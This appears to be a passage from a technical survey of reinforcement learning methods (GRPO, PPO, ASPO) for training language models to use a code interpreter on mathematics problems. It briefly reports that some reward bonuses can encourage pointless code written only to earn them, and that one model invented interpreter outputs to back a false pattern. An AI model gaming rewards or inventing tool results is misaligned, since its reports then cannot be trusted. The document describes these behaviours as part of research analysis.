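The code prints 5694, and 5 + 694 = 699. Before reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues' model worked in text, found N = 5624 and answered 629. The number 5624 has the required property but isn't the greatest that does, so the checker gives the answer −1, the same as any other wrong answer.

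GRPO calculates advantages by comparing attempts at the same problem. If R_i is the reward for attempt i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose three of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25, and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.25²), or about 0.968. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.25/0.968, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.75/0.968, about −0.77. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula removes differences in shift and scale.

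Rare successes get more weight. If only one of the eight attempts is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

The update then maximises the average, over all attempts, of

(1/n_i) · Σ m_t · min(ρ_t · A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

The sum runs over the tokens of attempt i. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tool outputs, and n_i is the number of tokens the model wrote. The ratio ρ_t is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε = 0.2, a token sampled at a probability of 10% in a correct attempt stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 12%. In a wrong attempt, it stops once its probability falls to 8%.

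PPO, the algorithm used in ReTool, clips its updates in the same way but calculates advantages differently. It trains a second model, called a value model, to predict the reward, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

As *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) points out, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A pointless tool call therefore becomes more likely if the answer was right, and a good program becomes less likely if the model made a mistake afterwards. *STRIDE* (2026) describes the same weakness in reasoning, where a reward for the final answer can reinforce redundant or spurious steps.

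Without the mask, a successful attempt at the example problem would also train the model to write "5694" itself, when it should wait for the program to print it. Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories needs the same mask, so in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) average the loss over only the text and code. In *AgentMath*, a later system from Tencent and Tsinghua University, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that masking in the supervised stage raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.5% on AIME 2024 and from 50.8% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. Jin and colleagues saw a larger gain, almost nine points, from masking search results during reinforcement learning, perhaps because retrieved passages are much longer than most program outputs.

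*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) notes that a tool's output stays in the context even when it is masked, and still affects the tokens that follow. This is necessary because the model has to learn how to respond to the output.

### TORL

For *TORL*, Li and colleagues trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5-Math without giving them example trajectories to imitate. They collected 75,149 competition problems with checkable answers and selected 28,740 of varied difficulty. The models made 16 attempts at each problem. By default, the harness allowed one interpreter call and ignored any later code, so the model had to finish in text.

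The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of the 30 problems), 14 points higher than a model trained in the same way without an interpreter. Li and colleagues' results table lists its average on five mathematics tests as 62.1%, 14.7 points above Qwen's own instruction-tuned model with an interpreter. But the five scores in the table average 56.1%, which makes the gain 8.7 points.

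Running code slows training. On eight GPUs, each training step took 118 seconds with no tool calls, 237 seconds with one and 288 seconds with two. Allowing a second call raised the smaller model's average accuracy by about two points.

Li and colleagues first tried a very fast interpreter that wasn't isolated from the training system. A bad program could have crashed the whole run, so they switched to a slightly slower sandbox.

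Li and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when an attempt contained code that failed to run. This didn't improve accuracy, even though correct answers contained working code more often than wrong ones did. They suspect that the penalty encouraged the model to write code too simple to solve the problem. Such a penalty also discourages attempts in which the model learns from an error message and recovers.

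### ReTool

Feng and colleagues, at ByteDance, used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and began with supervised training. They prompted a model to rewrite long text solutions to mathematics problems, replacing the manual calculations with code and its output. They kept the solutions that had the right format and final answer, and fine-tuned Qwen on them for two passes. Then they trained it with PPO, using rewards of +1 and −1 and no penalty for failed code.

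| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7 | – |
| Supervised stage only, with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Text-only reinforcement learning, 1,080 steps | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| ReTool, 400 steps | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The supervised stage alone did about as well as the full text-only training, which included a supervised stage with text solutions. Reinforcement learning with code then added 26 points on AIME 2024 and 15 on AIME 2025.

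However, the text-only result may be a weak baseline. Feng and colleagues' own comparison includes another text-only model of the same size and family, trained by reinforcement learning, that scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Luo and colleagues list a second such model that scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 but only 32.1% on AIME 2025.

Comparing the number of steps also overstates the savings in training time. If running code doubled the time per step, as it did for *TORL*, 400 steps with code would take as long as 800 in text, which is still fewer than 1,080 but by a much smaller margin. Feng and colleagues reduced the delay by running code on many machines at once, so their steps may not have been that slow.

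Feng and colleagues also applied their method to a version of the same model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long reasoning. After training, it scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025. They present this as a further improvement, but Luo and colleagues list the starting model at 72.9% and 59.0% without tools, so training it to use code does not seem to have raised its scores.

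*TORL* and ReTool differ in too many ways for their scores to show which method is better:

| | *TORL* | ReTool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math base, up to 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32 billion parameters |
| Supervised stage | None | Solutions with code added |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO |
| Tool calls per answer | One by default | Several |
| Evaluation | One run per problem, always choosing the likeliest token | Average of 32 runs with random sampling |
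| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 67.0% |

A score from a single run on 30 problems can rise or fall by several points through luck, so ReTool's scores are the more reliable measure of how often a model succeeds. They don't show that a supervised stage or PPO is better, because ReTool's model was also more than four times as large.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues later repeated the ReTool recipe on three smaller models, using GRPO. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 12.1% to 13.3% after the supervised stage and to 32.5% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length, fell from 43.8% to 40.8% after the supervised stage, then rose to 67.5% after reinforcement learning. The recipe therefore also works with GRPO, and most of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

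### Which behaviours emerged

Both groups described some of their models' behaviour as emergent, meaning that it appeared during training without anyone teaching it directly. Some of these claims are based on counts over many answers. In *TORL*, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps, and more of the code ran without errors. The model also wrote less code that had no effect on its answer, such as checks added after it had answered.

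In ReTool, nearly 98% of answers contained code by the end of training, and programs were almost five times as long as at the start. The model also started writing code earlier in its answers, which shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

The counts show that the model learned to use the interpreter almost always, although Feng and colleagues conclude that it learned when to use it. Almost always using it may be a good policy for AIME, but testing whether a model can choose would require problems that don't need code. Zeng and colleagues saw the number of tool calls triple when only correct answers earned a reward, which suggests that this kind of training can also teach overuse.

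The claims about self-correction are based on selected examples. Li and colleagues show one answer in which a program for evaluating a polynomial crashed and the model fixed it. The fix needed a second run, so the answer presumably came from a model allowed more than one call. In another example, about numbered balls, the model reached an impossible answer in text, checked it with code and adopted the program's result.

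Feng and colleagues' "aha moment" also comes from a single answer. The model's program crashed because a function was undefined, and it wrote, "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope." They point out that the training data contained no explicit examples of code correction. But the model already wrote things like "Wait, no" when reasoning in text before reinforcement learning, so extending the habit to code is a fairly small step. Neither group counted how often their models repaired code before and after training, which would be much better evidence than a single answer.

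In AgentMath, the model's self-correction clearly came from the training data. Luo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write about 14,000 examples of fixing failed code, and in the prompt they suggested the sentence "Oops, the code above appears to be throwing an error." The trained model uses that exact sentence in the answer they present as emergent self-correction.

AgentMath's growing use of code has a similar explanation. During reinforcement learning, the share of answers with code rose from 70% to 95%, and the average number of calls from 27 to 31. But a correct answer with N calls earned a reward of

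1 + min(1, 0.1 + 0.01 · N)

while a correct answer without code earned 1. Suppose three of eight attempts are correct, with 0, 10 and 30 calls. Their rewards are 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and their advantages are about +0.93, +1.27 and +1.61. The attempt with 30 calls gets a 73% larger push than the one that solved the problem in text. Luo and colleagues say this reward encourages efficient tool use, but it simply favours more calls. Some later methods reward early code use, which can also lead a model to write code that does nothing useful.

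Payoungkhamdee and colleagues used a language model to label and count behaviours in models that hadn't been through this training. Qwen3-8B revised an unsuccessful approach in 44% of its answers, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So how much a model corrects itself depends a lot on which model the training starts from.

They also added more planning, checking and revising to the supervised examples. After reinforcement learning, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on three mathematics tests from 44.7% to 49.5%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 74.0% to 65.6%.

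### What later work changed

AgentMath's biggest gains came from more and better training examples. Luo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 add code to long text solutions and guess what each program would print. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 35.3% on AIME 2024 after training on 20,000 of these raw examples. Correcting their format raised the score to 47.4%, and making sure the code ran raised it to 52.8%. Replacing the guessed outputs with real ones, adding examples of fixing errors, and masking the outputs from the training loss raised it to 60.5%.

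The model scored 78.4% after training on 300,000 examples without reinforcement learning, slightly more than the 76.2% it reached with 20,000 examples and reinforcement learning. Applying reinforcement learning to the 300,000-example version raised its score to 89.8%.

They also cut the time for a training step to between 750 and 900 seconds. Answers now averaged at least 24,000 tokens and dozens of calls, and a step took about an hour with the standard method. Their system keeps the GPUs working on other attempts while one waits for its code to run. It splits very long attempts into segments and spreads them over several steps, so that a few slow ones don't hold up the rest. It also shares work between machines better.

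Another change was to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) studied this with Countdown, a small arithmetic game in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The only tool was a calculator. The paper tested the models on 1,024 new problems, enough for fairly precise comparisons.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
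|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with calculator | 35.8 | 73.7 |
| RLOO, no calculator | 50.6 | 66.6 |
| RLOO, with calculator | 56.6 | 74.0 |
| GRPO, with calculator | 44.8 | 76.7 |
| DAPO, with calculator | 66.0 | 76.6 |

RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, which made up 60.7% of the groups in this experiment. It also allows slightly larger increases in a token's probability and gives every token equal weight in the update. Ordinary GRPO gives each attempt equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token failure gets a fifth of the weight of a token in a 2,000-token failure. As a result, the model can keep producing long wrong answers.

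Plain GRPO collapsed after about 30 steps, and the result in the table comes from just before that. Xu and Wang attribute the collapse to groups of attempts that gave no useful signal and to unstable division by the standard deviation. But they also sampled attempts less randomly for GRPO than for the other methods, so GRPO's formula may not be the only cause. *TORL* used GRPO and reported no such collapse. According to Xu and colleagues, another system, SimpleTIR, made training more stable by discarding attempts with a turn that produced neither code nor an answer.

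DAPO raised pass@1 by 30 points but pass@16 by only 3, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings. Access to a calculator improved both measures under RLOO.

One of Xu and Wang's examples suggests a limit to what a calculator can do. The model had to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. It failed all 16 times without a calculator and succeeded four times with one, using (99 − 11)/(48 − 46). But in the successful attempt Xu and Wang print, the model found this expression in text and used the calculator only to confirm it.

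In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the problem that every token receives the same credit. Their method starts with two text attempts at a problem. It looks for a point where the model was unsure how to continue, inserts a hint that leads into a block of code, and has the model finish the attempt twice from there. Doing this three times gives a tree with eight complete attempts.

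The value r of each branch is the share of attempts passing through it that end in a correct answer. Its advantage is

A = (r − r_root) + (r − r_parent)

where r_root is the share for the whole tree and r_parent is the value of the branch it grew from. Suppose half of all attempts are correct. At one fork, the original text continuation fails and both code continuations succeed, so the shared beginning has a value of 2/3. The beginning gets an advantage of +0.33, each code branch gets +0.83 and the text branch gets −1.17. With GRPO, the same opening tokens would be encouraged in two attempts and discouraged in the third.

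With Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, this method scored 73.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 70.6% with GRPO-style advantages on the same trees. Choosing the forks at random lowered the score to 66.8%, so where code was inserted mattered more than how credit was assigned. On Qwen3-8B, a method that rewards early code scored slightly higher than the tree method on both AIME tests.

Li, Xu and colleagues also report that on 36% of training problems at the start, and about 60% later, at least one code attempt succeeded while both text attempts failed. But each tree has six code attempts and only two text ones. If every attempt, code or text, had an independent 40% chance of success, this would still happen on 34% of problems. The later figure is better evidence that code helped, because independent attempts with equal chances of success would produce at most 47%, whatever that chance was.

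The following table compares reinforcement learning with and without code in the three studies that report both on AIME. Scores are percentages.

| Study and starting model | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2024, code | AIME 2025, text | AIME 2025, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.0 | 67.0 | 36.7 | 49.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 68.7 | 76.2 | 57.5 | 67.5 |
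| Li, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 66.1 | 68.9 | 56.1 | 57.6 |

Code helped in every case, but much less when text-only training already worked well. The studies also differ in their data, token limits and training methods, so the starting model may not explain the whole trend. Still, ReTool's 27-point advantage is a poor guide to the gain from code with a stronger model.

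### Why mathematics, and what it leaves untested

Reinforcement learning needs many graded answers. *TORL* made 16 attempts at each of 128 problems per step, which produced 2,048 answers. A program can compare these with the stored answers almost instantly, while a person who spent a minute on each would need 34 hours per step. A language model would grade faster than a person, but it makes mistakes, and training would reinforce any wrong answer it accepted.

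Competition problems also vary in difficulty, which makes it easier to find ones the model solves only some of the time, as GRPO requires. For AgentMath, Luo and colleagues had an earlier version of their model try every candidate problem eight times and removed those it solved every time.

The choice of problems also favours the interpreter, since many of them can be solved by searching through cases, like the example with N. None of these systems had to find a missing figure, clean up a messy file, interpret an ambiguous request or recognise that a question has no definite answer. *TORL*'s training also left out proofs, where a calculation alone isn't enough.

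Luo and colleagues tested only on mathematics, as did *TORL* and ReTool. Li, Xu and colleagues also trained only on mathematics, but they added the science questions of GPQA Diamond to their tests. Their 4-billion-parameter model adjusted how often it used code, making 3.8 calls per question on GPQA Diamond and 10.7 on AIME 2024. But on GPQA Diamond it scored only 1.1 points higher than the model trained in text, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.6 points higher. Gains have also been smaller in later work that trained models on a mixture of tasks.

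## Adding tool use to a model that already reasons well

A strong reasoning model can get worse at mathematics when it has access to a code interpreter. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* tested three Qwen3 models with and without a Python sandbox on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems harder than those in AIME. The "thinking" models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, while the "instruct" model answers more directly. Accuracy and pass@4 are percentages.

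| Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, with interpreter | Pass@4, text | Pass@4, with interpreter | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 66 | 62 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 79 | 68 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 66 | 58 | 1.38 |

The larger thinking model lost eight points while making almost no tool calls, so faulty programs can't explain the loss. Perhaps the description of the tool changed how the model reasoned, as irrelevant tools did in Paturi and colleagues' experiment. The harness may also have missed calls in an unexpected format. The instruct model lost the most, almost 12 points, although the researchers conclude that thinking models are more easily disrupted than instruct models.

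When a thinking model does run code, it often runs it too late. One problem asks how many different necklaces of 16 red and blue beads have no three neighbouring beads of the same colour, if rotated or flipped copies count as the same necklace. By Burnside's lemma, the answer is the average, over the 32 rotations and reflections, of the number of valid colourings each one leaves unchanged. The 30-billion-parameter model did the counting in text and got 2,420/32 = 75.625, which can't be right because the answer must be a whole number. It then put the same wrong counts into a program, which rounded the result down, and the model answered 75.

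After the training described below, the model used code for the counting itself. Its programs gave totals of 2,272 for the rotations and 544 for the reflections, so the answer was (2,272 + 544)/32 = 88. It then checked this with a different method, listing all 2,206 valid colourings and grouping the ones that were the same necklace, and got 88 again.

*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* found that a model may also deliberate at length without making progress when its reasoning conflicts with the interpreter's results. The paper is from the developers of CoRT, an earlier training method for reasoning models.

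### Choosing examples to imitate

The training recipe for the TRICE models, from *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, starts with supervised fine-tuning on another model's trajectories. The paper considers two possible teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. Both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with an interpreter, but GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%. GPT-OSS-120B wrote snippets averaging 137 tokens that built on variables from earlier calls, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer programs, averaging 325 tokens, that often repeated earlier definitions.

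The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. On BeyondAIME, the model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's trajectories averaged 29.3 tool calls and 37,200 tokens per answer, while the one trained on MiniMax-M2.7's averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens. The model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's trajectories was also more accurate. The researchers argue that a small model makes fewer mistakes in short snippets, can run them whenever it needs a result, and saves work by reusing variables. This is plausible, but the teachers also differed in how often they used code at all, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of snippet length.

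Next, they had GPT-OSS-120B attempt each problem several times with and without the interpreter, and kept those on which the interpreter raised accuracy substantially. They later added text-only solutions and removed examples longer than 16,000 tokens. The table shows, in percentages, how each choice affected the 4-billion-parameter model. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Training examples | HMMT 2025, code | BeyondAIME, code | BeyondAIME, text |
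|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| Random problems | 69.6 | 52.3 | – |
| Problems where code helped the teacher | 75.0 | 53.5 | 34.1 |
| The same, plus text-only examples | 78.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| The same, without long examples | 82.5 | 53.3 | – |

Training on suitable problems instead of random ones added 5.4 points on HMMT and 1.2 on BeyondAIME. HMMT has 30 problems and the model attempted each eight times, so 5.4 points is 13 more correct answers out of 240. The original model scored 68.8% on HMMT when reasoning only in text, so training on random problems did little more than recover the accuracy it lost when it was given the interpreter. On BeyondAIME, no version with code beat the original model's text-only score of 54.3% until the researchers added reinforcement learning.

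Training only on solutions with code made the model much worse at reasoning without code. Its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell by 20 points, and 44% of its answers reached the token limit. The model had learned to alternate between writing code and reading the output, and when it had no interpreter, it continued to write code and made up the outputs.

In one example, the model had to find the smallest positive whole number that isn't a sum of 7,263 terms, each a power of two with a plus or minus sign. It began with sums of four terms, wrote a program, and made up an output in which 31 could not be written as such a sum. In fact, 16 + 16 − 2 + 1 = 31. The model inferred a false pattern from this result and made up more outputs to support it. It eventually repeated nearly the same line more than 1,500 times, until it ran out of tokens.

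Adding text-only examples raised accuracy without tools to 49.0%, still below where it started, and reduced the share of answers that hit the limit to 19%. The researchers removed long examples to save time during reinforcement learning, but this also raised the HMMT score by 4.2 points. They suggest that the model had been copying the length of its teacher's answers along with the method.

### When to stop imitating

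A model's accuracy can fall early in supervised training and recover later. The researchers tested the 30-billion-parameter model after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training examples) and divided its learning into three stages: form, substance and noise.

In the first stage, the model called the interpreter much more often but became less accurate. An early version had learned to retry after an error but not to work out the cause. On a geometry problem, it received an error that the tool it had called didn't exist. It imported a library again, repeated the same call, and continued this way for more than 80 calls.

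In the second stage, the model's tool calls became more useful, and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose. In the third, the model learned to copy incidental features of its teacher's answers, such as their length, and accuracy levelled off or fell.

The researchers then started reinforcement learning from the versions after epochs 1, 8 and 16. Training collapsed from epochs 1 and 16, and only the epoch 8 version kept improving. The epoch 16 version had a higher pass@1 than the epoch 8 version, so choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing one that later failed. The researchers recommend choosing by pass@k and answer length instead. Pass@k shows whether the model still finds varied solutions, which reinforcement learning needs, and a rise in length can be a sign that the model is copying its teacher too closely.

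### Why training collapses

Reinforcement learning systems normally use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to update the weights. Both run the same model, but small numerical differences make them give the same token slightly different probabilities. This mismatch was about five times as large for the epoch 16 version as for the epoch 8 version.

Small differences in probability matter most for unlikely tokens, because the GRPO update depends on ρ, the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. If a likely token has a probability of 0.900 in one program and 0.901 in the other, the ratio is about 1.001. If a rare token has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.005, the ratio is 5. Clipping doesn't limit the effect of such a token in a wrong attempt. With an advantage of −1 and ε = 0.2, the update uses min(−5, −1.2) = −5. A few rare tokens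 can therefore cause a very large change to the weights.

Tool outputs can lead a model to write tokens it would otherwise rarely write. *SimpleTIR* (2025) compares training on single responses, with at most one block of code, to training over several turns. Single-response training ran smoothly, but multi-turn training had sudden gradient spikes and then collapsed. Tool outputs contain text that the model itself would be very unlikely to write. After reading them, the model wrote some unlikely tokens of its own in turns 2 and 3, and by turn 4 its response was nonsense. Masking the tool outputs in the loss doesn't prevent this drift, because they remain in the context.

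This may also explain why *TORL*, which defaults to one tool call, trained without collapsing. *SimpleTIR*'s filter for turns with neither code nor an answer is meant to keep the nonsensical attempts out of training.

In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai and colleagues attribute unstable training to unclear boundaries between the model's text and the tool's, unfamiliar text in tool outputs, and attempts that become too similar. They match the markers around code exactly and mask the tool outputs. They also remove the usual bonus for randomness and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model from the training objective. To keep attempts varied, they let the probability of unlikely tokens rise further in one update, and they raise the limit on tool calls from two to four during training.

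TRICE found that the way attempts were reused mattered most. The researchers first split each batch of attempts into four parts and updated the weights after each part. By the fourth update, the model had changed from the one that produced the attempts, and training soon collapsed. Making one update per batch, which keeps training "on-policy", stopped the collapse.

Training the 30-billion-parameter model included a further safeguard. This model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, using about 3 billion parameters at a time. The program that updates the weights can choose different sub-networks than the program that generated the attempt did. Making it reuse the original choices reduced the mismatch between the two programs and improved the final score.

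They deliberately chose hard training problems. They collected about 20,000 from competition books and puzzle websites, then removed proofs, problems that needed diagrams, and problems whose answers a program couldn't check reliably. A strong DeepSeek model tried each remaining problem eight times, and they kept those it solved fewer than six times. This left 4,325 problems, and they used each one both with and without the interpreter. They gave no reward for using tools because they expected problems too hard to solve in text to be enough incentive.

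### Results of the full recipe

The final models did much better with code and mostly kept or improved their reasoning in text. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, text | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| TRICE-4B, text | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
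| TRICE-4B, code | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, text | 88.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| TRICE-30B, text | 89.2 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| TRICE-30B, code | 99.2 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 80.3 |

BeyondAIME is more informative here than AIME 2025, on which TRICE-30B gave only two wrong answers in 240 attempts. Without an interpreter, the larger model scored 5.1 points higher on BeyondAIME after training, and access to the interpreter added another 11.5 points. About a third of the total gain therefore came from better reasoning in text. Someone comparing only the first and last scores would have credited the whole gain to tool use.

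TRICE-30B did about as well as its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, 92.5% on HMMT and 77.3% on IMOAnswerBench. Matching it with a quarter of the parameters is useful, but the recipe needed a teacher that already used tools well. Nemotron-3-Nano, another open model of about 30 billion parameters, also came close, with 80.0% on BeyondAIME. The same recipe raised the BeyondAIME score of GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools, from 76.0% to 81.0%.

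Outside mathematics, TRICE-30B scored 4.2 points higher than the original model on GPQA Diamond, 8.1 points higher on the science benchmark FrontierScience and 11.7 points higher on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. The original model worked in text without an interpreter in these tests, so the gains combine the effects of training and interpreter access.

### A bonus for early code

Another way to stop a model from leaving code until the end is to reward it for running code early. Lin and Xu tried this with Qwen3-8B, which normally wrote about 4,000 tokens before its first call. They expected earlier calls to encourage the model to explore with code. Their first version gave each correct attempt that used code a reward of

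R_i = 1 + r_i, where r_i = δ · clip((p_i − mean(p))/std(p), −c, c)

Here p_i is the position of the first call, c limits the size of the bonus, and δ is negative, so earlier calls get a larger bonus. The reward soon collapsed during training.

The trouble comes from the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages. When every attempt in a group is correct and uses code, the 1 appears in every reward and cancels out:

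A_i = ((1 + r_i) − (1 + mean(r)))/std(r) = (r_i − mean(r))/std(r)

The advantage now depends only on when the model first ran code. Suppose that in four correct attempts, the model first runs code after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. With δ = −0.1 and no clipping, the rewards and advantages are as follows.

| First call (tokens) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.126 | +1.26 |
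| 2,000 | 1.063 | +0.63 |
| 4,000 | 0.937 | −0.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.874 | −1.26 |

All four advantages would be zero without the bonus, but with it, training makes half of these correct solutions less likely. The last one has an advantage of −1.26, a stronger push than the −0.77 for a wrong answer in a group where three of eight attempts succeed. A smaller bonus doesn't help, because if δ is −0.001, the differences between rewards and their standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, and the advantages stay the same.

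AgentMath gives a bonus for each tool call. By the same calculation, when every attempt in a group is correct, this bonus would penalise the attempts with the fewest calls, unless training discards such groups.

Lin and Xu's solution, ASPO (Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization), leaves the reward alone. It first calculates the usual advantage from correctness, A_correct, and then adjusts it for correct attempts that use code:

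A_i = A_correct + clip(δ · (p_i − mean(p))/mean(L), −k · A_correct, k · A_correct)

L stands for the lengths of the correct attempts that use code. For example, a group of eight has three correct attempts, each with an advantage of +1.29. Their first code calls come after 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and their average length is 8,000 tokens. With δ = −2, the adjustments are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The final advantages are +1.79, +1.29 and +0.79, so training still encourages all three attempts.

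Because of the clipping, a correct attempt always keeps at least 30% of its original advantage when k = 0.7. When every attempt is correct, A_correct is zero, so the clipping limits are also zero and the timing of the code has no effect. Dividing by the average length rather than the standard deviation avoids exaggerating tiny differences when all the first calls come at nearly the same point.

ASPO made the model use code earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, the first call came after an average of 1,000 tokens instead of about 4,000, and the number of rounds of code rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the last problem in the set, the ordinary model used code in 12 of 16 attempts, with a median of two calls, while the ASPO model used it in all 16, with a median of 13. Lin and Xu read many of the answers and found no trivial code that the model had inserted just to earn the bonus.

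But accuracy didn't change. ASPO is a good way to influence a model's style without harming its answers, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that running code earlier solves more problems. A developer who pays for each call would have been better off with the ordinary model. In the necklace example, the trained model did better because it used code to replace an unreliable count, and an early call that did something else wouldn't have helped.

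### Teaching a model to check and backtrack

A developer can try to teach a model better habits for using code, instead of rewarding when it runs code. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues studied four habits: checking intermediate results (verification), revising an approach that fails (backtracking), dividing a problem into smaller goals, and working backward from the desired result. On a set of symbolic puzzles, Qwen3-8B backtracked more often than two older models and was far more accurate. It used each of the other three habits in at least 96% of its answers.

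To test whether the habits could be taught, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 add them to ReTool's supervised examples and trained three models on the original or the enriched examples. The table gives average percentage scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, which has 500 competition problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised, original | Supervised, enriched | Then reinforcement learning, original | Then reinforcement learning, enriched |
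|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.2 | 33.1 | 35.2 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 52.1 | 45.1 | 74.0 | 65.6 |

The enriched examples also made the Coder model's wrong answers shorter, so it wasted fewer tokens on them. Only Qwen3-8B, which could already reason at length, did worse with the enriched examples, even though it learned the intended habits.

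Even the original examples lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2025 score from 37.9% to 27.3%, though they raised its MATH500 score from 73.7% to 88.2%. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the model's difficulties. After supervised training with either version of the examples, its answers were much shorter than before. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on enriched examples also used words such as "wait", "check" and "let" less often than the one trained on the originals. These words often mark the points where a model reconsiders or sets up a new step. Neither explanation is established, because the researchers didn't vary length or vocabulary separately.

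A follow-up with Qwen3-8B-Base, which lacks the later training in reasoning, supports the idea that the starting model matters. Supervised training on the enriched examples gave this model an average score about 7% higher than training on the originals. This fits the TRICE results, in which careless imitation also damaged abilities the model already had.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also tried to bring out these habits without training. Each time Qwen3-8B was about to stop reasoning, they replaced the end marker with a word that made it continue. Adding "let" twice raised its score on optimisation puzzles from 20.0% to 23.2%, but adding "wait" twice lowered its score on search puzzles from 58.4% to 55.0%. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, all three words they tried lowered scores on most kinds of puzzle. Longer reasoning was therefore no more reliable than earlier code at improving results.

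Models trained to use tools may still ignore correct results. Xu and colleagues told such models when to trust their code, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on AIME 2025. The improvement at 32 attempts suggests that some of the remaining failures came from models repeatedly failing to use results they already had, rather than just from bad luck in a single attempt.

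## Training on many kinds of task and with both tools

A program can grade answers to many puzzles and planning problems, as it can in mathematics, so these tasks also suit reinforcement learning. *R1-Code-Interpreter* uses 144 of them to test whether the training approach of *TORL* and ReTool works beyond mathematics. The tasks come from three public collections, SymBench, BIG-Bench Hard and Reasoning-Gym, and each task has more than 200 questions. In Blocksworld, for instance, the model lists moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, and a script checks whether the moves work. The researchers picked 107 tasks at random for training and held back the other 37 for testing.

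The researchers began with supervised training on solutions by GPT-4o that mixed text and code, keeping about 6,500 with correct answers. They then used GRPO, with five attempts per question and up to eight code runs per attempt. A correct answer earned 1 point, with small adjustments for format and for taking too many turns.

The gain from GRPO shrank as the number of tasks grew. With 50 questions per task, the gain was as much as 27.4 points for a single task but only 3.3 points for all 107. A different single task might have gained much less. Many of the 107 tasks stayed below 10%, often at zero.

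### Why a mixture of tasks teaches less

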